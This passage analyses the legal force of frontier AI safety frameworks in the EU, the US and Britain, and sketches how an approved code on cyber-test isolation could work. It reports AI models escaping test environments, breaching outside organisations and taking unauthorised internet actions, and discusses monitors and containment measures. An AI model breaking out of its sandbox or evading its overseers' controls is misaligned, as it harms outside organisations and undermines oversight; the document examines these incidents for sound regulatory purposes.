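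The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024 and drew 354 written submissions. The second followed on 19 December and was 66 pages long, up from 36. The chairs published the third on 11 March 2025 and took written comments until the end of that month, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). After another round of meetings and comments, the final version came out on 10 July, more than two months late.

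The whole process was still fast, taking less than a year. HSE has already spent longer than that revising its code on lead. But the speed had drawbacks. The Act's rules on codes are unclear in several places. The chairs also had to promise not to disclose details of the drafting for five years without the AI Office's permission, which makes it hard for outsiders to find out why particular passages changed between drafts.

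### Has anyone "approved" it?

On 1 August 2025 the Commission published an opinion that the code met the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The AI Board made its own assessment. Digital Policy Alert reports that the opinion allowed for later changes to the code and further monitoring.

This may not count as approval. Article 55 refers to an "approved" code. Under Article 56(6), the AI Office and the Board assess whether a code is adequate, and the Commission may separately "approve" it through an implementing act, a formal measure that goes through a committee of member states. The article uses "approve" only for the Commission's procedure, and the Commission has not reported using that procedure for this code.

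In 2025, a Commission question-and-answer page linked the code's legal effect to an implementing act, but the Commission's guidelines, issued eight days after the code, said a finding of adequacy was enough. The guidelines' reading fits the Act better, because it means an implementing act adds something beyond a finding of adequacy, and the Commission has since followed that reading. But a provider in a dispute could still argue that no approved code exists. In Britain, HSE's written notice of approval avoids this problem.

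### What the Safety and Security chapter requires

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter is for the few companies whose models have systemic risk. It contains ten commitments, the first of which is to write a framework, put it into practice and keep it up to date.

The framework has to deal with at least four risks:

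- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

For these risks the developer defines "tiers", which resemble the capability thresholds in existing frameworks. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model can already do. The framework also describes the safeguards required at each tier and estimates when the developer will reach the next one.

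Suppose a developer sets a cyber tier at the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. The developer has to explain how it will test for that ability and which safeguards it will add. If testing shows that a new model has the ability, the developer may go ahead only if it concludes that the risk is acceptable with those safeguards and a margin for error. Otherwise it must reduce the risk, which may mean holding the model back or withdrawing it.

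The developer must send the AI Office its framework and a report on each model, including evaluation results and the reasons for releasing it. Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model too, with exceptions such as when it is similar to one already shown to be safe. The developer also commits to protecting model weights from theft, reporting serious incidents promptly, and building safeguards that can withstand deliberate attack.

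Some of these rules address weaknesses in the voluntary frameworks, such as the uncertainty Stelling and colleagues found about who makes the final decision. The code requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that the system works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concludes that this part of the code needs more clarification than the neighbouring measures on resources and risk culture, and supplies a detailed checklist. The code also requires a record of how and why a framework has changed, so a company can weaken its commitments only if it explains why.

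The main weakness remains that the developer decides where to set its tiers and how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office can challenge those choices, but the code contains no figure that would settle the dispute, like the 16°C in Britain's workplace code. A regulator may therefore find it easy to prove that a company has no cyber tier, but much harder to prove that an existing one is too high.

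### Who signed, and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral also signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign the code. In July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint would matter if it were right, because a code that only helps companies comply should not add duties. Article 55 still applies to Meta, but without signing, the company loses the easier way to demonstrate compliance and can expect more questions.

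The American government also objected and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Bertuzzi expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, so companies were under some pressure to sign. That pressure is milder than the pressure in section 17, though, and a signatory may withdraw at any time.

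The list of full signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has since shrunk from 28 in an earlier version to 21 in the current one. Eight small organisations have left and one has joined. The large American signatories all remain, but major Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

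The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. The requests showed that the office expected companies to have either signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way. The office asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

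The first serious test of the code involves two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. In November it asked for more, including how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

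The Commission could open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission itself has confirmed only that it requested information and is assessing the replies. It has not yet found that any provider broke Article 55, so nobody knows how much weight it would give to a company's adherence to the code.

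The case may depend on whether the Act covers internal testing, because the Act exempts research activities and both companies' models escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but lawyers quoted in Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, disputed that the Act reaches that far. The code tells signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development. If the lawyers are right, a developer could ignore that part of the code without breaking the law while a model is still in the laboratory. Legislators elsewhere could avoid this dispute by stating in the statute that the duty to manage risks covers internal testing and use.

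It is also hard to check what companies report. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers call on the Commission to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

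### Revision, general validity and standards

The AI Office has said it will review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due no later than summer 2027. It also chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply the code. The taskforce's fourth meeting, in July 2026, covered the safety and copyright chapters, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

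The AI Office will invite existing signatories to sign any revised text, which will not bind any that decline. A revised British code, by contrast, applies to every employer. The EU's method gives developers more influence over later versions, because the office may hesitate to add a requirement that would lead a large signatory to decline.

An implementing act could reduce that influence by giving the code "general validity" across the EU. The European Commission describes this power in its guidance on a related code on labelling AI-generated content. General validity might do little more than confirm that following the code is one way to demonstrate compliance. On a stronger reading, it would make the code the only acceptable way, even for companies that never signed. That would go further than section 17 or Queensland's binding codes, which both allow other methods. The Commission still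 calls the code a voluntary tool and has announced no plan to change its status.

Harmonised standards are further off. Under the Act, the code is a stopgap until a standard is published, but months after the code was finished, the Commission had not yet asked the European standards bodies to write one for general-purpose models. Until a standard is published, no developer of a frontier model can claim the presumption of conformity.

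## What legal force do safety frameworks have in the United States and Britain?

The United States has no code like the EU's, but a safety framework can have legal consequences there. California makes large developers follow the frameworks they publish, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. Regulators can treat a broken safety promise as deception, and courts can use frameworks as evidence of what a careful developer would do. Six companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Britain has decades of experience with approved codes but no statute on frontier models.

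### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 calculations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Each of these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

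- expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights and the developer's own use of its models. The Act sets no minimum standard for any of them. For instance, a developer must describe its approach to outside assessment but can choose the assessors and decide what they see.

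California's requirement that developers "comply with" their frameworks gives those frameworks legal force. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, describes the commitments in them as legally binding. If a developer breaks one, California's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies if a developer doesn't publish a required document, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

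An analysis for the California Legislature records that lawmakers cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million before they passed the bill. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine a provider 3 per cent. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so a long-running failure could bring one penalty or many.

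### Why the same lapse can be lawful at one company and not at another

SB 53 largely holds each developer to what its own safety framework says. Suppose two developers find that their new models could help someone make a biological weapon. Developer A's framework promises that experts will spend two weeks trying to break the safeguards before release, but A stops after one week. Developer B's framework promises only "appropriate" testing, and B tests for a day.

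The Attorney General has a straightforward case against A and probably none against B, although B did much less. If an approved code recommended two weeks of testing, both developers would have departed from it. Under a rule like section 17, both would then have to show that they had met the underlying duty in another way.

SB 53 is stricter than section 17 in one respect. If Developer A had an excellent reason for stopping early, such as a better method that found every weakness in a week, it could have a complete defence under section 17. A would still have failed to comply with its framework under SB 53, although the size of the penalty depends on how serious the violation was.

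A developer can avoid this problem by promising less. SB 53 also lets it rewrite its framework if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The Act was already in force when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment in February 2026, and it allows a change like that on those terms.

SB 53 also lacks the general duty that an approved code depends on. Its opening findings say that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but none of its operative sections requires due care. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

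Supporters of the lighter approach think lawmakers do not yet know enough to set common standards. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that acting early could entrench ineffective rules, while waiting could leave the public exposed. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, because companies design their own practices and government checks their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

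Checking is the weaker part of this arrangement. SB 53 requires developers to send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months, and protects employees who report serious dangers. But it gives no authority the power to test a model or inspect a company. Developers can also redact published documents to protect trade secrets and security, as long as they keep the full version for five years.

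Two smaller provisions of SB 53 come closer to the British model. The first says that the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least as strict as California's. Under the second, a developer that chooses to follow the document complies with the state's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the document's standards, and failing to meet them is a violation. California can therefore give legal status to guidance that others wrote, but only on incident reporting.

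The other provision protects whistleblowers with a reverse burden of proof. If an employee shows that reporting a danger probably contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. This is a higher standard than the balance of probabilities, which applies to defendants under section 17.

### The first test of SB 53

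SB 53 had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, but it did not cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed bill, told Pho that the narrower law had been a mistake.

Developers may not have to report a break-in at another company that does no serious damage, because it can fall outside the definition of a "critical safety incident". They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Before passing the bill, lawmakers narrowed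 some of these categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, said his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic and examining the Hugging Face attack (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

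Bonta may have a case even if OpenAI had no duty to report the attack. A framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI promised particular precautions in its framework and did not take them, that would be a separate violation. There appears to have been no penalty under SB 53 so far, so nobody knows how strictly a court would hold a developer to the wording of its framework.

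### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a major amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment, set out in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced that version with rules much closer to California's. Both states have therefore considered a general duty that could have supported an approved code, but neither has such a duty.

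| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What must the framework describe? | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how the developer "handles" the same topics |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
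| Who receives reports? | Office of Emergency Services | A dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services |

The requirement for detail should make New York's frameworks easier to enforce, because a developer that promises only to do what is "appropriate" in its framework may not comply. New York still lets developers choose their own safeguards.

New York's office will also have more power than its Californian counterpart. To develop, deploy or operate frontier models in the state, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office every two years and share its running costs. The office can make rules to implement the Act and may consider requiring developers to publish or report more information. The Act does not expressly allow it to set safety standards.

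Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. Its law goes further than the other two by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditors will check whether companies have met their own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a company with weak standards could still pass.

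### Treating a broken promise as deception

Consumer protection law applies to safety promises whether or not a statute requires them. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In general, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and matters to their choices. A developer that tells customers it tests every model for dangerous capabilities, and then skips the tests, could be liable even if nobody is hurt.

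The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long used this rule against companies that break their privacy promises. Facebook settled one such case in 2012 by agreeing to an order restricting its conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over claims that it had violated the order. This sequence is typical because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order.

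In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The FTC has not said that either company broke a promise in its framework.

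The FTC would face some difficulties in bringing a deception case based on a framework. Few customers read these documents, so it might struggle to show that a particular passage affected what anyone bought. Many frameworks are worded so conditionally that they commit developers to very little, and a framework with a warning that it may change is hard to present as a permanent commitment. The ban on unfair practices could cover some of these cases because it does not depend on a promise. The FTC would have to show that a practice caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

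States have similar laws, and private groups can sometimes use them. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026). This claim is much broader than one about a missed test or a late report.

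The same Californian law also covers "unlawful" practices, which lets plaintiffs base a claim on a breach of another statute. A nonprofit might therefore argue that a developer acted unlawfully by ignoring its own framework, even though only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. SB 53 preserves existing legal remedies, which would help the nonprofit's case, but a court might decide that the legislature meant to leave enforcement of frameworks to the state. The nonprofit would also have to show that it had lost money or property. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this test if it diverted staff time or other resources to deal with the practice.

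### Negligence and industry custom

People harmed by a frontier model could also sue for negligence, arguing that the developer failed to take reasonable care. American courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of what is reasonable, but they do not have to accept it as enough.

The best-known authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeals court decision. Two tugs were towing coal barges in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs had heard the storm forecast on the radio and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Their owner could argue that few operators supplied them, but the court held the owner liable because a suitable set was cheap and would have let the crews avoid the storm. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

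Under the ruling, a frontier AI developer with no protection for its model weights would find it hard to defend itself after a theft, because nearly all published frameworks cover weight security. A developer that used the same weak safeguard as all its competitors could still be liable if a better one was available at a reasonable cost. Deemed compliance would remove liability in the second case.

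A developer's own framework can be evidence too. If a company wrote that a model needed a certain safeguard and then released the model without it, an injured person could argue that the company knew about the risk and how to reduce it. Courts often admit internal rules for this purpose without treating them as the legal standard, partly because a company that sets high standards could otherwise be worse off than one that sets none.

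California may give injured people a further advantage. Under its Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if the defendant broke a statute and caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut this by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done. If a court applied the rule to SB 53, breaking a framework could create this presumption in a civil claim. Section 17 creates no such presumption in Britain. Nobody has tested the argument, and a court might find that SB 53 is mainly meant to provide transparency rather than to prevent injuries.

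Negligence law sets standards slowly. A claimant normally has to wait until somebody has suffered harm, and then prove that the developer owed the claimant a duty of care and that its carelessness caused the harm. Proving this could be difficult if a criminal misused the model. The result would also depend on the facts of one case, so other developers might learn little from it about which safeguards they needed.

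### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed an accord on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists four layers: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

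The White House has since added deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Missing either date would not by itself break any law.

The accord could still have legal effects through the other routes. A company that falsely claimed to have completed an audit might be liable for deception, and it might also be liable under SB 53 for misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. If most large developers adopted the minimum standards, a court could treat those standards as evidence of industry custom. SB 53 also requires a framework to describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". A developer that wrote the accord's standards into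 its framework would have to follow them or face penalties in California.

This is the American route most likely to produce a common text, because all six companies would work to the same minimum. Its usefulness will depend on how specific the standards are.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. A federal law could strengthen or weaken the state rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress replaced the state laws with a vaguer national duty, developers could have fewer enforceable commitments than they do now.

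### Britain's position

In 2023, the UK government asked developers to publish their safety policies and recommended thresholds precise enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached them. But it doubted that the science of testing was good enough to define reliable tests for every risk.

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models. After it won, media reports suggested that a bill would make developers' existing voluntary commitments legally binding and give the AI Safety Institute, the government's model-testing body, more independence.

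The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) supported binding duties but warned against copying the voluntary commitments into an Act, since some would not translate easily into legal requirements. It recommended that Parliament set principles and leave thresholds, testing methods and other technical details to expert bodies. Robens and colleagues had proposed much the same division for workplace safety. The paper also argued that the AI Safety Institute should not become a regulator, because it relied on developers' trust to do its technical work. On that view, the AI Safety Institute, Britain's most obvious source of expertise, could advise on a code but should not enforce it.

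The government has not introduced the bill. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for dedicated AI legislation, but the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come first (Business Quarter, 2026, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*). Burnham plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

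An international agreement might help Britain avoid rules that conflict with other countries', especially since the largest developers are American. But it would not normally create duties that a British court could enforce against a company. Parliament would have to pass a law, and until it does, there is no frontier AI statute under which a British regulator could approve a code.

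## How could approved status for frontier AI practices be set up?

A legislature that wanted an approved code for frontier AI would first have to write the legal duty behind it. It would then have to choose an approving body, decide what that body could approve, and settle how much weight the code would carry and in which proceedings. Model testing is a good example to work through, because in 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into real organisations' systems during tests.

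### The duty behind the code

If a government endorsed a document telling developers to check whether their test environments were cut off from the internet, but passed no law, a prosecutor would have no offence to charge. Section 17's presumption would be useless, because it only helps to prove an offence.

British law already has one duty towards outsiders. Section 3 of the 1974 Act requires employers to protect people who do not work for them from risks to their health or safety, so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE regulates AI where it affects health and safety in the workplaces HSE covers, so it could probably approve a code on, say, AI-controlled machinery that might injure visitors. But a model that steals passwords or customer records does not normally endanger anyone's health. A law on frontier AI would need a wider duty, which for testing might read:

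> A developer that tests a frontier model for dangerous capabilities must take adequate precautions to protect people and organisations outside the company.

This invented duty uses the word "adequate" instead of "so far as is reasonably practicable" so that the prosecutor has to prove the precautions were inadequate. A code's presumption helps most in proving that. A broader duty, limited to what is reasonably practicable, could supplement this one by covering dangers that no rule addresses yet.

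### Who would approve it?

An AI law could separate drafting, approval and ministerial consent, as section 16 does.

Much of Britain's expertise is in the AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. The Tony Blair Institute proposed that AISI should monitor developers' compliance and publish the results, while existing regulators handled enforcement, at least at first. A new regulator might take several years to set up. In the meantime, ministers could impose penalties based on AISI's evidence, with safeguards against politicising them. This stopgap would fit badly with section 16, because the same minister could consent to a code and then fine a company for departing from it.

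The AI Security Institute also tests models itself. In August 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute would be well placed to advise on a code about testing, but it should not approve rules it might have to follow.

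### Turning a company's practice into a clause

The approving body could start from the practices Anthropic drew up after its own incidents. In August Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them, and said it was following them internally too:

- By default, cyber tests should run in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the model itself, and testers should verify this before every evaluation.
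- Before the tests begin, the model should try to escape from the environment under close human supervision.
- Each prompt should tell the model which systems it may and may not touch.
- A monitor should watch each run, and should alert a human and end the run if the model goes beyond what the test allows.

Section 16 would let the approving body adopt only the part on isolation. Even so, it would do better to write its own version. Anthropic's practices allow for tests that need the internet, but Anthropic works out with each tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes too far. A code should not leave that decision to one developer. The advice on escape attempts would also be hard to enforce, because it recommends testing "at length" without saying how much is enough. Verified isolation is easier to put into a clause:

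> Before each test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, the developer should confirm by experiment that the test environment has no internet connection other than the one needed to run the model, and record the result. This applies even if a contractor provides the environment.

The record matters because a prosecutor has to prove that the developer departed from the code. It may be hard to prove that nobody ran a check, but a missing record would itself be a departure.

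The sentence on contractors addresses a problem reported in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the test environment had left an internet connection open. Without that sentence, each company could argue that the check was the other's job.

### The clause in court

If the clause had the weight of a British approved code, departing from it would create a rebuttable presumption. The table shows how section 17's rules would then apply to four imaginary prosecutions.

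| What happened in the test? | Did the developer follow the clause? | What would the court do? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checked, and the model used an open connection to break into a company | No | Treat the precautions as inadequate unless the developer proves otherwise |
| Nobody checked, and the connection was open, but the model never used it | No | Treat the precautions as inadequate unless the developer proves otherwise |
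| A recorded check found no connection, but the model escaped through an unknown software flaw | Yes | Require the prosecutor to prove that the precautions were inadequate |
| The test needed the internet, so the developer left it on and monitored the model | No | Treat the precautions as inadequate unless the developer proves that monitoring was enough |

The first case resembles what happened at Anthropic, which reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had got into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. It concluded that carefully checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In a prosecution on similar facts, though, the break-in would already be strong evidence that the precautions were inadequate, so the code might add little.

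The code would make more difference in the second case, where nobody has come to harm. The prosecutor would otherwise need experts to argue that an unchecked environment was inadequate, but under the code the missing check would be enough to shift the burden of proof to the developer. An inspector with powers like HSE's could also order the developer to start checking before its next test. Waiting for a break-in would be a poor way to find such lapses. Anthropic did not discover the earliest of its incidents, which dated from April, until July, and the two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

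OpenAI's incident was more like the third case, because its models broke out of an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. A developer that had checked the isolation and recorded the result would have followed the clause. The prosecutor would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that adequate precautions required more, such as first letting the model attack the environment under supervision. Under a rule of deemed compliance, the prosecution would probably fail even if the developer had suspected that its environment was weak. That is a good reason not to attach deemed compliance to such a new clause.

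In the AI Security Institute's test, as in the fourth case, the model had internet access by design. A developer could defend a test like this by proving that its monitoring protected outsiders well enough. If experts were evenly divided on whether the monitor could have stopped the model in time, the court would have to convict. This could discourage useful tests, so the approving body might write a separate clause for tests that need internet access.

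Another advantage of the duty is that the court would not have to decide why the model misbehaved. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend), but a month later it blamed both. A prosecutor would only need to prove that the developer's precautions were inadequate.

The prosecutor would still need the developer's records. Anthropic has voluntarily given METR wide access for an independent investigation of the incidents, initially for eight weeks, and is letting staff share confidential information, but another developer might refuse.

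### Should the code count outside criminal trials?

Section 17's presumption applies only in criminal trials, whereas the AI laws in California, New York and the EU rely on financial penalties rather than criminal prosecution. In a civil case, the authority would normally have to prove a breach only on the balance of probabilities. The presumption would therefore change less than in a criminal trial, and it would raise fewer concerns about fairness. It would mainly help the authority when the evidence was evenly balanced or when the developer held most of it.

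The legislature would also have to decide whether victims could rely on the code. The presumption would help a company whose systems had been damaged by a model, because the company would know very little about how the developer had run the test.

Britain has the further problem that most frontier AI development takes place abroad. Parliament could apply the duty to tests in Britain, and perhaps to any developer that offers its models there. But as the Tony Blair Institute warned, Britain has limited power to change how foreign developers behave. Fining a company with few British assets could be difficult.

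### Content too sensitive to publish

A code on biological weapons might need to specify the exact questions testers should ask a model. Publishing these questions could help an attacker and would let a developer train its model to pass the test.

Models for handling sensitive audit reports already exist. A new California law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets AI auditors redact their reports to the state to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving full reports to company boards and sometimes to regulators, with shorter versions for the public.

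A code differs from a report because it would be unfair to hold a company to a clause it could not read. Because there are few frontier developers, the approving body could feasibly publish the requirement to run an official test and give each developer the questions in confidence. A court could hear evidence about the questions in private. The public could not judge whether the test was any good, so experts independent of both the developers and the approving body would need to review it.

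### What have others proposed?

The California bill SB 813 began as a plan to protect certified AI developers from lawsuits. The state's Senate Judiciary Committee analysed the March 2025 version in *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). Under that version, the Attorney General would have chosen private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Each body would have submitted a plan for judging developers, and the Attorney General could not have modified that plan. If a certified model injured someone or damaged their property, its developer would have had a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct. Senator McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, stressed that the standards would be public and voluntary.

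The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis objected that immunity gives companies less reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. Opponents included both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California.

Lawmakers then reduced the legal weight of certification. Under the May 2025 version, certification would have created only a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. This was nearly the reverse of section 17, because it would have favoured the developer.

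By mid-2026 the bill included audits against an "advanced safety standard" and a state commission on AI standards, according to a California Assembly analysis. The state would have developed the standards itself, bringing California closer to an approved code. Lawmakers removed the commission and the state standards on 24 August, according to a letter from BSA, a software trade association. BSA welcomed those changes but still thought the bill was premature.

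The governor signed what was left of SB 813 in September. By 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating independent organisations as expert auditors, and it must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers do not have to hire these auditors. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Failing to meet such a standard does not in itself create liability. Section 17 begins with a similar rule but adds a presumption, which SB 813 does not have.

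A companion law, AB 1405, sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). From 2029, only registered auditors will be allowed to audit the controls that companies need to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both laws and called for mandatory national requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). California therefore has a way to approve auditors but has not approved any of the practices they check.

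Brundage and colleagues propose something closer to section 16. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would write auditing standards, the government would give them final approval, and auditors that fell short could lose their accreditation. The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first, which matches the best current practice, would be the baseline for frontier AI in general. The leading developers would aim for the second, where auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on the company's own statements. The top two levels are not yet feasible. An approved code would fit this scheme well because it would give auditors a common standard to use alongside each company's own promises.

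*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) goes further, proposing a statutory body that would set common capability thresholds and specify what every developer had to do on reaching each one. The body could require audits, impose fines and license models before release. This would make developers' duties easier to compare, but developers would have less room to use other methods than under a British-style code.

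None of these proposals is modelled on Britain's approved codes. The closest is a proposal about ordinary workplaces from IOSH, a professional body for safety practitioners. IOSH wants HSE to help oversee AI and enforce its responsible use, and says inspectors would need more staff and expertise to do so.

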